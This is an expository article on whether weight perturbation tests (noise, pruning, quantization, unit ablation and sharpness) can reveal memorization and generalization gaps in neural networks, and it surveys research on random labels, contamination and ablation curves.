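# Can sensitivity to weight perturbations reveal memorization in neural networks?

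## Memorization, generalization and the ways to disturb a trained network

A weight-perturbation test slightly changes a trained neural network's weights and measures how much worse it performs. The test might reveal memorization if, as conjectured, smaller changes are enough to disrupt a network that stored its training examples one by one than one that found a general rule. If this held reliably, an auditor could learn how well a network will do on new data without having any.

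A neural network consists of simple computing units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias (treated here as another weight), and passes the sum through a fixed function, commonly one that turns negative sums into zero. The result, called the unit's activation, becomes an input to the next layer. After training, the weights are fixed, but the activations still change with the network's input.

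A training algorithm sets a network's weights by running the network on examples with known answers, computing a loss (a number that grows as the answers get worse), and shifting each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The training loss is the average loss over these examples, and the test loss is the average over examples from the same source that were not used in training. The generalization gap is performance on the training data minus performance on fresh data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) defines its size as $|L_{\mathcal{D}}(h) - L_S(h)|$, where $L_S(h)$ is the error rate of the trained classifier $h$ on its training sample $S$ and $L_{\mathcal{D}}(h)$ is the probability that $h$ misclassifies a new example from the same distribution $\mathcal{D}$.

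Memorization, broadly defined, means fitting particular training examples in a way that does not carry over to new ones. A network that only memorized would score perfectly on its training data and no better than chance on new data.

### Why training accuracy cannot reveal memorization

Such networks are easy to make. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, both with the true labels and with every training label replaced by a random one. With the true labels, a network with about 1.6 million weights reached 100% training accuracy and 85.75% test accuracy. With random labels and the same settings, the same network also reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, no better than guessing. On ImageNet,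 which has more than a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

Training did not reveal the difference either, since fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily with the fraction randomized.

So two networks can have the same architecture and a perfect training score even though only one of them is useful on new images. Measures that depend only on the architecture, such as the number of weights, cannot distinguish them either. The two networks differ in their training data and their learned weights, and someone who has only the trained network can examine only the weights.

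Later work made the result less strange. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) defined memorization as the behavior of networks trained on noise, and compared it with training on real data. After one pass through real data from each of 100 random starts, many examples were consistently classified correctly or consistently misclassified, as one would expect if some fit shared patterns and others do not. With noise, examples differed much less in how often they were classified correctly. Networks seem to learn simple patterns first and memorize afterwards. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) points out that simple non-neural models can also fit noisy labels and still generalize, and argues that decades-old theory based on compressibility explains this. Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt that the simplicity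 of a single trained model explains as much as the word "simplicity" suggests. Neither side treats a perfect training score as evidence for or against memorization.

### Five things called memorization

"Memorization" covers more than fitting random labels. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists about ten definitions for language models alone. Five senses matter for perturbation tests, and a network can memorize in one sense but not another.

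Fitting random labels is the cleanest case of memorization, because there is no rule to find and all the success must come from memorizing. It is also artificial, because ordinary networks both memorize and generalize. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, gave each ImageNet image a random label as well as its correct one. They trained an image classifier on the correct labels only, and trained one extra layer to predict the random labels from the classifier's internal features. By the end of training, that layer got about 70% of them right. The classifier had therefore kept a lot of detail about individual images while learning a task that generalizes. Penalizing this detail raised test accuracy by 1.5 points on ImageNet but lowered it on the smaller CIFAR-100.

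A second sense applies to one example at a time. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, asks what happens to the network's answer on a training example if that example is missing from the training data:

$$m_i = P_{\text{with}}(i) - P_{\text{without}}(i)$$

Here $m_i$ is the score of example $i$, $P_{\text{with}}(i)$ is the probability that a network trained on the whole training set gives the example its training label, and $P_{\text{without}}(i)$ is the same probability for a network trained on everything except that example. Both probabilities are over the randomness of training, such as the random starting weights. If 98 of 100 networks trained with an odd photograph of a heron label it correctly, but only 10 of 100 trained without it do, the score is 0.88. Feldman suggests calling a label memorized when the score exceeds a fixed constant such as 0.5. *Counterfactual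 memorization* is a similar score for text. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates it as the average accuracy on a passage among models whose training subset contained it, minus the average among models whose subset did not.

Exact estimates of the score for 50,000 examples would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained thousands of networks on random 70% subsets and, for each example, compared the networks trained with it to those trained without it. About 32% of ImageNet's training examples scored 0.3 or more. These memorized examples improved test accuracy. Removing them all lowered it by about 3.4 points, while removing an equally large random set lowered it by 2.6.

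Feldman's explanation is that real data have a long tail of rare kinds of example, many of which occur only once in the training set. A learning algorithm cannot distinguish a one-off anomaly from the only training example of a kind that will appear again, so it has to memorize both to do well on the second. This complicates the conjecture about fragility, because a good network may have done a lot of both memorizing and learning general rules.

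The kind of memorization that matters in copyright and privacy disputes is verbatim recitation, in which a language model is given the beginning of a training passage and continues it exactly. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested for this with Wikipedia passages and OLMo 2 32B, a language model whose training data are public. With continuations of ten tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), the model reproduced 7.54% of passages from its training data. It also reproduced 1.84% of passages written after the training data ended, because their continuations were predictable. At 50 tokens the two rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, which makes longer matches much better evidence of memorization.

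Training text can also have a detectable effect on a model that will almost never reproduce it. Cooper and colleagues measured the probability that Llama 3.1 70B assigns to each passage of *The Da Vinci Code*. Their threshold was the highest probability the model gave to any passage of a later book by the same author, excluding quotations of older text. Passages covering 68.5% of the novel exceeded this threshold, but the model would generate only 12.3% of the novel word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage.

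Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in the training data, so it is a property of the data rather than the weights. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems drawn from public code, is a well-documented case. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), every frontier model the company probed could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks.

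That is contamination with recitation, but contamination often occurs without it. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small language models on web text mixed with zero to 3,162 copies of a mathematics test. With up to ten copies, scores stayed close to those of a clean model, and at around 100 copies they reached the ceiling. Rewording the problems or changing their numbers removed the gain. The effect of contamination can also fade. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, inserted benchmark questions up to 144 times early in training and found that the advantage on those questions vanished after enough further training on other text. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the finding, with some sign that the effect of the heaviest contamination may not disappear entirely.

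Contamination sometimes produces a sort of generalization. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), a model fine-tuned on data that included reworded questions from a reasoning benchmark gained 12.6 points over a clean model on *other* questions from that benchmark. Its score was inflated, but a test for memorized examples could reasonably find none.

Finally, a shortcut is a rule that works on the training and test data but fails when conditions change. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons were in the other two corners. The network learned to classify the pictures by position rather than shape. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than chance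 once the positions changed.

Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, found the same thing in a popular collection of real and fake news. A simple word-counting classifier scored 0.9935 on $F_1$, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1. In a naive split of the data, 19.4% of the test articles also appeared in the training set, but removing these duplicates and two other leaks lowered the score only to 0.9814. The classifier was recognizing the house style of a news agency. On a separately built collection of political claims, both the classifier and a neural network trained on the same articles ranked true and false statements barely better than chance.

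Such a classifier has not memorized anything in the broad sense given above. Its rule works on new articles from the same source, and 543 labelled articles were enough to reach 0.933, so leaving out any single article should hardly matter and most of Feldman's scores should be near zero. Perturbation tests might still detect a shortcut, but expecting that would require a separate argument.

### Four ways to disturb a network

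Weight noise adds a random number to each weight: $w' = w + \sigma\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ usually drawn from a normal distribution and $\sigma$ controlling the size of the noise. Every weight changes, most of them slightly. Each draw produces a different network, so measurements need to be averaged over several draws.

Pruning sets some weights to zero, often the smallest ones, and leaves the rest unchanged. It can also zero all the weights of chosen units. The natural measure of its size is the fraction of weights removed.

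Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision. On a grid with steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.237 becomes 0.2, and no weight within the grid's range moves by more than 0.05. Plain rounding is deterministic. Engineers already quantize models to save memory, so of the four disturbances, this one takes the least extra work to study.

Unit ablation changes a network's activations rather than its weights, although people often group it with the other interventions. It fixes a unit's output, usually at zero, so the size of the change depends on the input. If a unit's activation is 3.2 for one photograph and 0 for another, ablating it at zero changes the first computation and leaves the second untouched. Dropout, a common training technique that Zhang and colleagues describe as randomly masking elements of a layer's output, is unit ablation applied during training.

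The two kinds of disturbance are equivalent in one case. If a unit's activation function maps zero to zero, pruning all its incoming weights and its bias has the same effect as ablating it by setting its output to zero. Pruning has no equivalent for fixing a unit at its average output, and adding a little noise to every weight does not correspond to ablating any set of units. Some of the best-known evidence on fragility comes from deleting units, so it does not necessarily apply to weight noise.

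### Drawing a sensitivity curve

A sensitivity curve plots a network's performance on a fixed set of examples, first undisturbed and then under increasingly large disturbances. The invented figures below give training accuracy in percent, averaged over several draws of weight noise, with $\sigma$ given as a fraction of the typical weight size. Network A was trained on true labels, network B was trained on random ones, and network C's origin is unknown.

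| Noise size $\sigma$ | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 98 | 90 | 98 |
| 0.2 | 92 | 65 | 80 |
| 0.3 | 80 | 35 | 14 |
| 0.4 | 60 | 15 | 11 |
| Area under the curve, divided by the range of $\sigma$ | 87.5 | 61.9 | 61.9 |

The last row is the usual summary score, the average accuracy across the range. It equals the area under the straight lines joining the points, divided by the width of the range. A high score means a robust network.

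B and C tie on this score even though their curves are very different. C holds up well until the noise reaches 0.2 and then collapses. If the experimenter had stopped at 0.2, the scores would have been 97.0 for A, 86.3 for B and 94.0 for C, and C would have looked similar to A. The experimenter also chooses the unit in which to express the noise, the examples on which to measure, and whether to record accuracy or loss. Any of these choices, like the range of noise, can change the ranking.

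### The audit question

Adding noise to a model's weights requires access to them, so someone who can only query the model cannot run this test. It is limited to the developer's staff, outside evaluators who have been given access to the weights, and, for models with downloadable weights, anyone with the necessary hardware.

An auditor with trusted test data has little use for a whole-model perturbation test, because they can measure the generalization gap directly. But such data are hard to get. Public benchmarks leak, as SWE-bench Verified did, and writing private ones takes experts and money. Outsiders can seldom check a benchmark against the training data, because they usually don't have it. Even with the data, a search for overlapping text misses paraphrased questions that still inflate scores, as *Excess Separability* (2026) points out. A signal from the weights would avoid many of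 these problems, though the auditor would still need some examples to run through the perturbed network.

The verdict can concern a whole model or a single example. A model-level verdict is that the network has a large generalization gap, meaning it will do much worse on fresh data than on its training data. An example-level verdict is that the network memorized a particular photograph or passage. Feldman linked the two by proving that the average leave-one-out score equals the generalization gap in expectation. But different sets of scores can have the same average. A gap of 20 points could come from a fifth of the examples scoring 1 and the rest 0, or from every example scoring 0.2, in which case the network has memorized nothing by the 0.5 threshold.

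For the whole model, the question is whether the sensitivity curve separates networks with a large gap from networks of the same design with a small gap, and how often it errs. For a single example, the question is whether disturbing the weights hurts performance on memorized examples more than on equally difficult ones that the network never trained on. Both questions require a comparison. An auditor can interpret Network C's score of 61.9 only by comparing it with the scores of reference models, which are networks whose past exposure to the data is known.

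## Why memorizing should make a network fragile, and what deleting units showed

The usual argument for expecting memorization to make a network fragile comes from Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*. They imagined two networks trained on the same large set of labelled examples. One stores the label of every example, and the other learns the structure that the examples share. The network that stores labels should be easier to damage, for three reasons that build on each other:

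1. Memorizing needs a longer description. A description of a network that stores 50,000 unrelated labels has to list all of them, while a rule takes less space.
2. A longer description occupies more of the network, so the memorizing network has fewer idle units.
3. The fewer idle units there are, the likelier a random disturbance is to hit something the network needs.

Morcos and colleagues called this a rough intuition, and noted that it assumes the memorizing network uses a non-negligible fraction of its capacity. The point about description length is hard to dispute when the labels are random, because nothing much shorter than the full list would reproduce them. (Short descriptions also come with a formal guarantee about the generalization gap, but this argument does not rely on it.)

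However, having more idle units doesn't necessarily make a network more robust, because robustness depends on how much damage each disturbance does as well as how often one hits a useful unit. Suppose two networks have 1,000 units each. In the first, every unit stores the answers to a different 50 of the 50,000 training images. In the second, ten units implement a general rule and the other 990 do nothing. Deleting 100 random units from the first network removes a tenth of its answers. It guesses those and still scores about 91% on a ten-class task. After the same deletion, the second network can apply its rule only if all ten useful units survive, which happens about 35% of the time. Otherwise it guesses, so it averages about 41% and is the more fragile network despite its 990 idle units.

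So the conclusion also requires that either the rule has spare copies or each memorized answer depends on many units at once. We need experiments to find out whether either is true of real networks.

### Deleting units from networks trained on shuffled labels

Morcos and colleagues trained a small fully connected network on MNIST (handwritten digits), an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. Each filter produces a grid of activations, which counts as a single unit here. In each dataset they shuffled the labels of a chosen fraction of the training images, which kept the number of images per class the same but broke the link between image and label.

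They then set the outputs of more and more units to zero, in ten random orders, and recorded accuracy on the training data, including the examples with shuffled labels. Test accuracy would not have helped, because a network trained on fully shuffled labels is at chance on test data before any units are removed. On all three datasets, networks trained with shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on true labels.

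However, the order of the curves did not always match the fraction of labels shuffled, so the test was more reliable for detecting shuffling than for measuring how much there was. The results also depended on the experimenters' choices. They deleted units from every layer of the MNIST network but only from the last three layers of the other two networks. They set the deleted units' outputs to zero because fixing each unit at its average output did more damage.

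Deleting units one after another could miss information that a network spreads over combinations of units. So in a second experiment, Morcos and colleagues added normally distributed noise to all the activations at once, scaled to how much each unit's activation varied over the training set. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the networks trained on shuffled labels were again clearly more sensitive. Weight noise might separate the networks better or worse than activation noise does, because a draw of weight noise stays the same for every image and reaches the activations only after being multiplied by the inputs.

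### Networks trained on true labels

Auditors are more likely to face networks trained on real data, which generalize to different degrees, than networks trained on shuffled labels. To come closer to that case, Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of identical design on CIFAR-10 with its true labels, varying only the random starting weights, the order of the data and the learning rate (the size of each training step). The five networks that generalized best were more robust to having units deleted than the five that generalized worst.

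Across all 200 networks, a larger area under the ablation curve correlated with a smaller generalization error. The networks formed clusters separated by an abrupt change in robustness, which may only mean that training tends to end in a few distinct kinds of solution. The correlation also appeared within clusters, which suggests that the abrupt change does not fully explain it.

Morcos and colleagues trained 192 CIFAR-10 networks, two for each of 96 combinations of settings such as learning rate and batch size (the number of examples used in each training step). The rank correlation between the area under the ablation curve and test accuracy was 0.914, where 1 would mean that both put the networks in exactly the same order. They also drew random sets of 48 settings and from each set chose the setting with the largest area. It was the best setting 13% of the time, one of the best five 83%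 of the time and one of the best ten 98% of the time. On average, its test accuracy was 1 percentage point below the best.

That is encouraging for someone without test data, since measuring the area under the curve requires only training examples. But the result only ranks networks that share an architecture and training data, and gives no cut-off for judging a network on its own. Learning rate and batch size could also affect test accuracy and robustness separately. And if some settings trained badly, those networks would have had low test accuracy and a curve that started low, which would raise the correlation without any memorization.

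In a smaller experiment, Morcos and colleagues followed single networks through training. Engineers often stop training when test loss starts to rise, which they normally need held-out data to detect. On MNIST, the area began to shrink when training and test loss began to diverge. For a CIFAR-10 network, the rank correlation between area and test loss during training was −0.728. Morcos and colleagues described the sweep and this experiment as proofs of principle, and said that more complicated datasets would need further work.

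Disturbing the weights gives similar results. In *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Kuhn, Lyle and colleagues (2021) removed as many of the smallest weights from trained CIFAR-10 networks as they could while keeping training loss within 10% of its original value. Networks left with a smaller fraction of their weights tended to generalize better.

The fraction of a network that was idle predicted how well it generalized, but the number of weights left was a poor predictor. Among networks of the same design but different widths, the wider ones generalized better and needed a smaller fraction of their weights, but a larger number of them. This doesn't fit well with an argument that starts from description length, because a longer list of remaining weights takes longer to write down.

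### Training methods that move the curve

Batch normalization, a common technique, rescales each unit's activations to a standard average and spread, then multiplies them by a learned factor. Morcos and colleagues trained four CIFAR-10 networks with it and four without, and those trained with it were consistently much more robust to deleting units. They took this as a sign of how batch normalization might help generalization. It also makes auditing harder, because a network without batch normalization could look like a memorizer when compared with one that has it.

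*AL2* (2020), a paper on a training method that adds a loss term for the activations, contains a clearer case of the score rising without much change in the performance it is supposed to predict. For part of training, a network with dropout performed about equally well with and without the extra term, but the area under its ablation curve was larger with it.

Robustness during training can even predict the opposite of what it predicts in a finished network. In *The Generalization-Stability Tradeoff In Neural Network Pruning*, Bartoldson, Morcos and colleagues (2019) pruned filters at intervals during training and recorded how much test accuracy fell after each round. Networks that lost more accuracy tended to finish with higher test accuracy. The correlation between stability under pruning and final accuracy was −0.73 for one architecture and −0.43 for another, although very damaging pruning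 stopped helping. They favored the explanation that pruning acts like noise during training, and that a network which recovers from it ends up with a loss that is less sensitive to changes in the weights. This is compatible with the ablation results on finished networks, but it means that an auditor should not read a large drop in a half-trained network's accuracy as a sign of memorization.

Dropout is the most difficult case for the argument because it removes units during training, much as the test does afterward. Morcos and colleagues expected a memorizing network with enough capacity to copy the information in one unit to several others. Training would encourage just enough copies to withstand the dropout rate used.

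To check, they trained MNIST networks with dropout rates of 10%, 20% or 30%, on true labels and on fully shuffled ones. All the networks lost little training accuracy as long as the fraction of deleted units stayed below the dropout rate. Above that rate, networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy much faster than those trained on true labels, which were similarly robust at all three dropout rates.

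An ablation test that stopped at 20% could therefore have missed the difference between a network that learned digits and one that learned 60,000 arbitrary labels. Higher dropout rates did make memorizing harder, as training on shuffled labels took longer and ended in a worse fit. But when a network memorized the labels anyway, dropout made the memorization harder to detect by deleting units.

Copies in several units can protect a memorized answer from deletion. If the answer depends on one unit, deleting 20% of units at random destroys it 20% of the time. If three units hold copies and any one is enough, the chance falls to 0.8%. Deleting half the units raises it to 12.5%.

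### How much room memorized labels need

Copies are possible only if the network has room for them, which brings back the claim that a longer description occupies more of the network. For random labels, one can work out roughly how much. A label drawn at random from ten equally likely classes carries $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits of information, so the labels of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images hold

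$$50{,}000 \times \log_2 10 \approx 166{,}000 \text{ bits}.$$

In a network with a million weights, that is 0.17 bits per weight. Computers commonly store each weight in 16 or 32 bits, but training cannot use all of them, so measured capacity is a more realistic comparison. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured how many bits of random labels small Transformers (the type of network behind language models) could store. Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of weights, at about 0.78 bits per weight.

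The table applies that figure to three cases in which all the training labels are random. Based on the layer sizes they report, Morcos and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had about 7.8 million weights. A standard 50-layer residual network has about 25 million.

| Training set and network | Bits in the labels | Bits per weight | Times the labels would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one million weights | 166,000 | 0.17 | 4.7 |
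| CIFAR-10, the 11-layer network | 166,000 | 0.02 | 37 |
| ImageNet, a 50-layer network | 12.8 million | 0.5 | 1.6 |

These numbers are rough because convolutional networks may store labels less efficiently than small Transformers, and the estimate leaves out whatever a network needs to tell 50,000 images apart. Still, the margin on CIFAR-10 is so wide that description length alone cannot force a memorizing network to use most of its units, though it might on ImageNet with fully random labels.

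A longer description does raise the minimum network size. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained CIFAR-10 networks of eight widths on random labels for between a sixteenth of the images and all of them. The width needed to fit the labels grew roughly as the number of images to the power 0.4, so doubling the number of random labels required a network about 1.3 times as wide. Since the number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width, this is not far from a fixed number of weights per label. But in a network well above the minimum size, training determines how much of the network the labels occupy.

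Networks also don't seem to store each label in its own place. If they stored random labels independently, the number of times a network had to see an image before memorizing its label would not depend on the size of the training set. Attri and Guth found that this number fell as the training set grew, even when the images were random pixels with no shared structure. They could not explain why, but the result suggests that the example of the 1,000 units, with one unit per batch of stored answers, is too simple.

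Direct evidence of redundancy comes from networks whose training was not designed to encourage it. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) gave 10% of the training images wrong labels and let the network memorize them. They then reset one layer to its random starting weights and retrained only that layer, using only the correctly labelled images. For most layers, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, although the layer had not been retrained on those images. The other layers evidently held enough information to restore those answers.

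This weakens the explanation for the ablation results, but not the results themselves, which are measurements. Memorizing networks were fragile in those experiments even though they had room not to be, possibly because ordinary training rarely rewards spare copies of a memorized answer. If so, the fragility comes from certain training methods, and a different method could remove it.

### Which answers break first

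The score so far has been average accuracy over a whole training set, but Maini and colleagues also tested individual images. They searched for the units that mattered most to a given training image and zeroed them one by one until the network's prediction changed. Mislabeled images required about a third as many deletions as correctly labeled ones, and often only about five. For both kinds of image, the important units were scattered over many layers.

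This result supports the idea that individual memorized answers are fragile, but the deleted units were chosen for the particular image, and random deletion would rarely remove the same five. The result is also weak evidence about the network as a whole, because nine tenths of its training labels were correct and those answers were harder to change.

Memorization is easier to identify in arithmetic, because the rule is known exactly. In addition modulo 97, sums wrap around like hours on a clock, so 60 + 50 gives 13. In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained a network with 500 hidden units on half of the 9,409 possible sums, after replacing 35% of the training answers with random ones. With nothing to discourage memorizing, the network got nearly all the unseen sums right and also reproduced the roughly 1,600 wrong answers in its training data. Its generalization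 gap was close to zero, even though it had memorized about a third of its training data.

In this task, the units that carry the rule are easy to recognize because their weights rise and fall like a wave as the input number increases. Doshi and colleagues ranked the units by how wave-like they were and removed them one at a time. When they removed the least wave-like units first, the network stopped giving the memorized wrong answers and test accuracy stayed high. Removing the most wave-like units first lowered accuracy on both the test sums and the correctly labelled training sums, but the network kept giving the memorized wrong answers.

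That is the opposite of what the fragility argument implies. Memorized answers can outlast the general rule if the damage falls on the units that carry the rule. The removal was deliberate, however, and random deletion would hit both groups of units. Doshi and colleagues also had a reason to think the rule would withstand random damage better. The rule needs waves of about 49 different frequencies, so a network with 500 units can have several units for each, whereas the memorized answers have no spare units. They used this redundancy to explain why training with dropout favors the rule. Redundancy is also the assumption missing from the original argument, because the rule is robust due to its spare units, and its short description has little to do with it.

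With batch normalization, the memorizing units remained in this task, but the network learned small multipliers for them, so they contributed little to its answers. Something similar might partly explain the robustness that Morcos and colleagues saw in image networks, since deleting a unit that contributes little has little effect. But this may not carry over, because Doshi and colleagues found that in deeper networks and a small Transformer, batch normalization only helped memorization and the rule coexist.

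### Recovering general structure from networks that memorized

The arithmetic network had clearly done both at once. More recent work has found general structure even in networks that perform poorly on test data.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained networks on modular addition with 113 numbers and up to 80% of the training answers wrong. With that much noise, the networks often gave wrong answers to new sums. Liu and Lu then treated each hidden unit's weights as a mixture of waves and kept only the strongest one. The filtered network answered new sums almost perfectly, so the original network had learned the rule, but the memorized noise had interfered with its answers. A network built from the discarded waves did poorly on new sums but still reproduced many of the memorized wrong answers.

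Deleting whole units improved test accuracy, but by far less than filtering did. Liu and Lu kept only the units that ranked highest on how wave-like they were, or on a general measure of how strongly each could affect the output. Many units seem to have contributed to both the rule and the memorized answers. Doshi and colleagues had found a neater division, with less noise and a different activation function. When the rule and the memorized answers share units, deleting units can't cleanly separate them, and a fall in accuracy after deletion reflects the loss of both.

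Applying the same filtering to the output layer of a Transformer cut its accuracy on the memorized wrong answers from 100% to 36.8% and raised its test accuracy from 76.8% to 87.8%. This filtering requires knowing what form the rule takes, which is possible in arithmetic but rarely elsewhere.

For images, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, used a probe, a simple classifier that works from one layer's activations. For each class, the probe finds the main directions in which the activations vary over the training images with that label. It assigns a new image to the class whose directions lie closest to the image's activations. The probe used the same corrupted labels as the network. When 72% of the MNIST training labels were changed, the network got 34% of test images right, and the probe got over 80% right from some of the later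 layers.

With 72% of labels changed at random, about 28% of the images labelled "3" are still real threes, against about 8% for each other digit. The probe can do better than the network because it picks up the most common class under each label, while the network has also learned the exceptions. A probe on at least one layer did better than the network in every combination of dataset, architecture and partial corruption tested, except for a ResNet-18 (an 18-layer residual network) on CIFAR-10 at the lowest level of corruption.

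Some of the structure comes from the images rather than from training. In a follow-up, *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) found that the same probe scored well above chance on untrained networks with random weights. In the early layers of ResNet-18 with heavily corrupted labels, it even beat the network's best test accuracy at any point in training. For most of the other networks, the probe's accuracy and the network's own rose together early in training. The network's accuracy then fell as it fitted the wrong labels, while the probe's fell much less.

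Gupta, Saha and Rai (2026) found a similar pattern in *Probing Layer-Wise Memorization and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks via Model Stitching*, where they joined layers from networks trained on partly wrong labels to layers from networks trained on correct ones. Giving a memorizing network clean early layers greatly reduced memorization and improved generalization. When the early layers were noisy and the later ones clean, the combined network could not memorize perfectly, which they took to mean that later layers matter most for memorizing. An ablation test limited to the last three layers, like the ones on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, might therefore give a different result from one that covers the whole network.

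Ketha and Ramaswamy's follow-up also shows most directly that the network could use this structure. They built a simpler probe with one direction per class, then replaced the weights of the network's final layer with those directions, leaving all earlier weights unchanged. The edit used only the corrupted labels and no further training, yet most of the networks immediately did better on test images. ResNet-18 was again an exception, and at low levels of corruption the edit made it worse.

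## Sharpness: measuring how loss rises when weights move

The ablation experiments disturbed networks until the networks failed. Small disturbances are easier to analyze because a formula predicts how much they raise the loss. The formula measures sharpness, which is how fast a network's loss rises as its weights move away from their trained values. A network with low sharpness is called flat.

### The average rise and the worst-case rise

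Write $w$ for the trained weights and $\delta$ for the change made to them. For small changes, the loss is approximately

$$L(w+\delta) \approx L(w) + g^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta.$$

Here $g$ is the gradient, which lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. At a minimum every slope is zero, so only the last term can raise the loss.

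Suppose each weight receives independent, normally distributed noise with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The average of $\delta_i \delta_j$ is then $\sigma^2$ when $i = j$ and zero otherwise, so only the diagonal of the Hessian counts:

$$\mathbb{E}[L(w+\delta) - L(w)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} H_{ij}\,\mathbb{E}[\delta_i\delta_j] = \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H).$$

The trace of the Hessian, $\mathrm{tr}(H)$, is the sum of its diagonal entries. It also equals the sum of its eigenvalues, which are the curvatures of the loss along a particular set of perpendicular directions.

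The worst-case rise is the largest one that any change of length $\rho$ or less can cause. The most harmful change goes entirely in the direction with the largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} L(w+\delta) - L(w) \approx \frac{\rho^2}{2}\,\lambda_{\max}.$$

If training stopped short of a minimum, the slopes still cancel out of the average rise in loss, because random noise goes uphill as often as downhill, but they don't cancel out of the worst-case rise. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* that the worst-case rise for a small radius then depends mainly on the slope and only slightly on curvature.

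The two measures can disagree completely. Take two networks with 100 weights each, both at a minimum and both with a trace of 100:

| | One eigenvalue of 100, the rest 0 | A hundred eigenvalues of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average rise at noise $\sigma = 0.1$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation of the rise between noise draws | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Worst-case rise at radius $\rho = 0.1$ | 0.5 | 0.005 |

The two networks are equally sharp by the average rise in loss, but the first is a hundred times sharper by the worst-case rise. The rise also varies more between noise draws for the first network, because its loss depends on how far the noise moves the weights in a single direction. Most draws raise its loss only slightly, while a few raise it a lot. Although both measures use a setting of 0.1, the random noise moves the weights farther. Noise of 0.1 on each of 100 weights has a total length of about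 1, ten times the worst-case radius.

Real Hessians fall between these extremes. *Rényi Sharpness* (Zhang, Sun and Liu, 2025) reports that they have a few very large eigenvalues, many middling ones and a tail near zero. The largest eigenvalue does not reflect most of these, and the trace mainly reflects the middling ones. The paper's measure divides the eigenvalues of one layer by their sum and scores how uneven the results are. This score correlated strongly with generalization in the paper's experiments. In the example, the first network is as uneven as possible and the second is perfectly even. However, multiplying every eigenvalue by ten would make a network ten times as sensitive to noise without changing its score. If unevenness is what matters, the size of the loss rise under noise is the wrong thing to measure.

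The formulas describe only the start of a sensitivity curve, where doubling the noise quadruples the rise in loss, so they can't be used to predict a later collapse like that of the hypothetical network C.

### Batch size and the first correlations

Much of the modern interest in sharpness comes from a problem with training on large batches. Larger batches let more computers share the work, but the resulting networks often did worse on test data. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) trained six networks on image and speech data, once with batches of 256 examples and once with batches of a tenth of the training set. Both versions of each network fitted the training data almost perfectly, but the large-batch version had lower test accuracy in all six cases, by 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points.

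"On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning" measured sharpness by searching for the combination of weight changes that raised the training loss most. Each weight could move by up to a thousandth of the sum of its absolute value and one, so a weight of 0.5 could move by up to 0.0015. Networks trained with large batches were between 9 and 220 times as sharp as those trained with small batches. For the deeper of two CIFAR-10 networks, the score was 925 with large batches and 8.7 with small ones.

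Keskar and colleagues suggested that small batches give noisy training steps, which push the weights out of narrow valleys but not out of wide ones. To explain why wide valleys should generalize, they cited a 1990s version of the description-length argument for robustness, which says that weights in a wide valley tolerate rounding and so can be described more briefly.

Their figures support a link between sharpness and test accuracy within a given network, but they don't show that sharpness can be compared across networks. With large batches, the MNIST network became 167 times as sharp and lost 0.2 points of test accuracy, while the deeper CIFAR-100 network became 33 times as sharp and lost 5.3 points. The loss also rose steeply in only about 5% of directions, so random noise mostly moves the weights in directions where the loss rises little. This makes these networks more like the first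 column of the table than the second.

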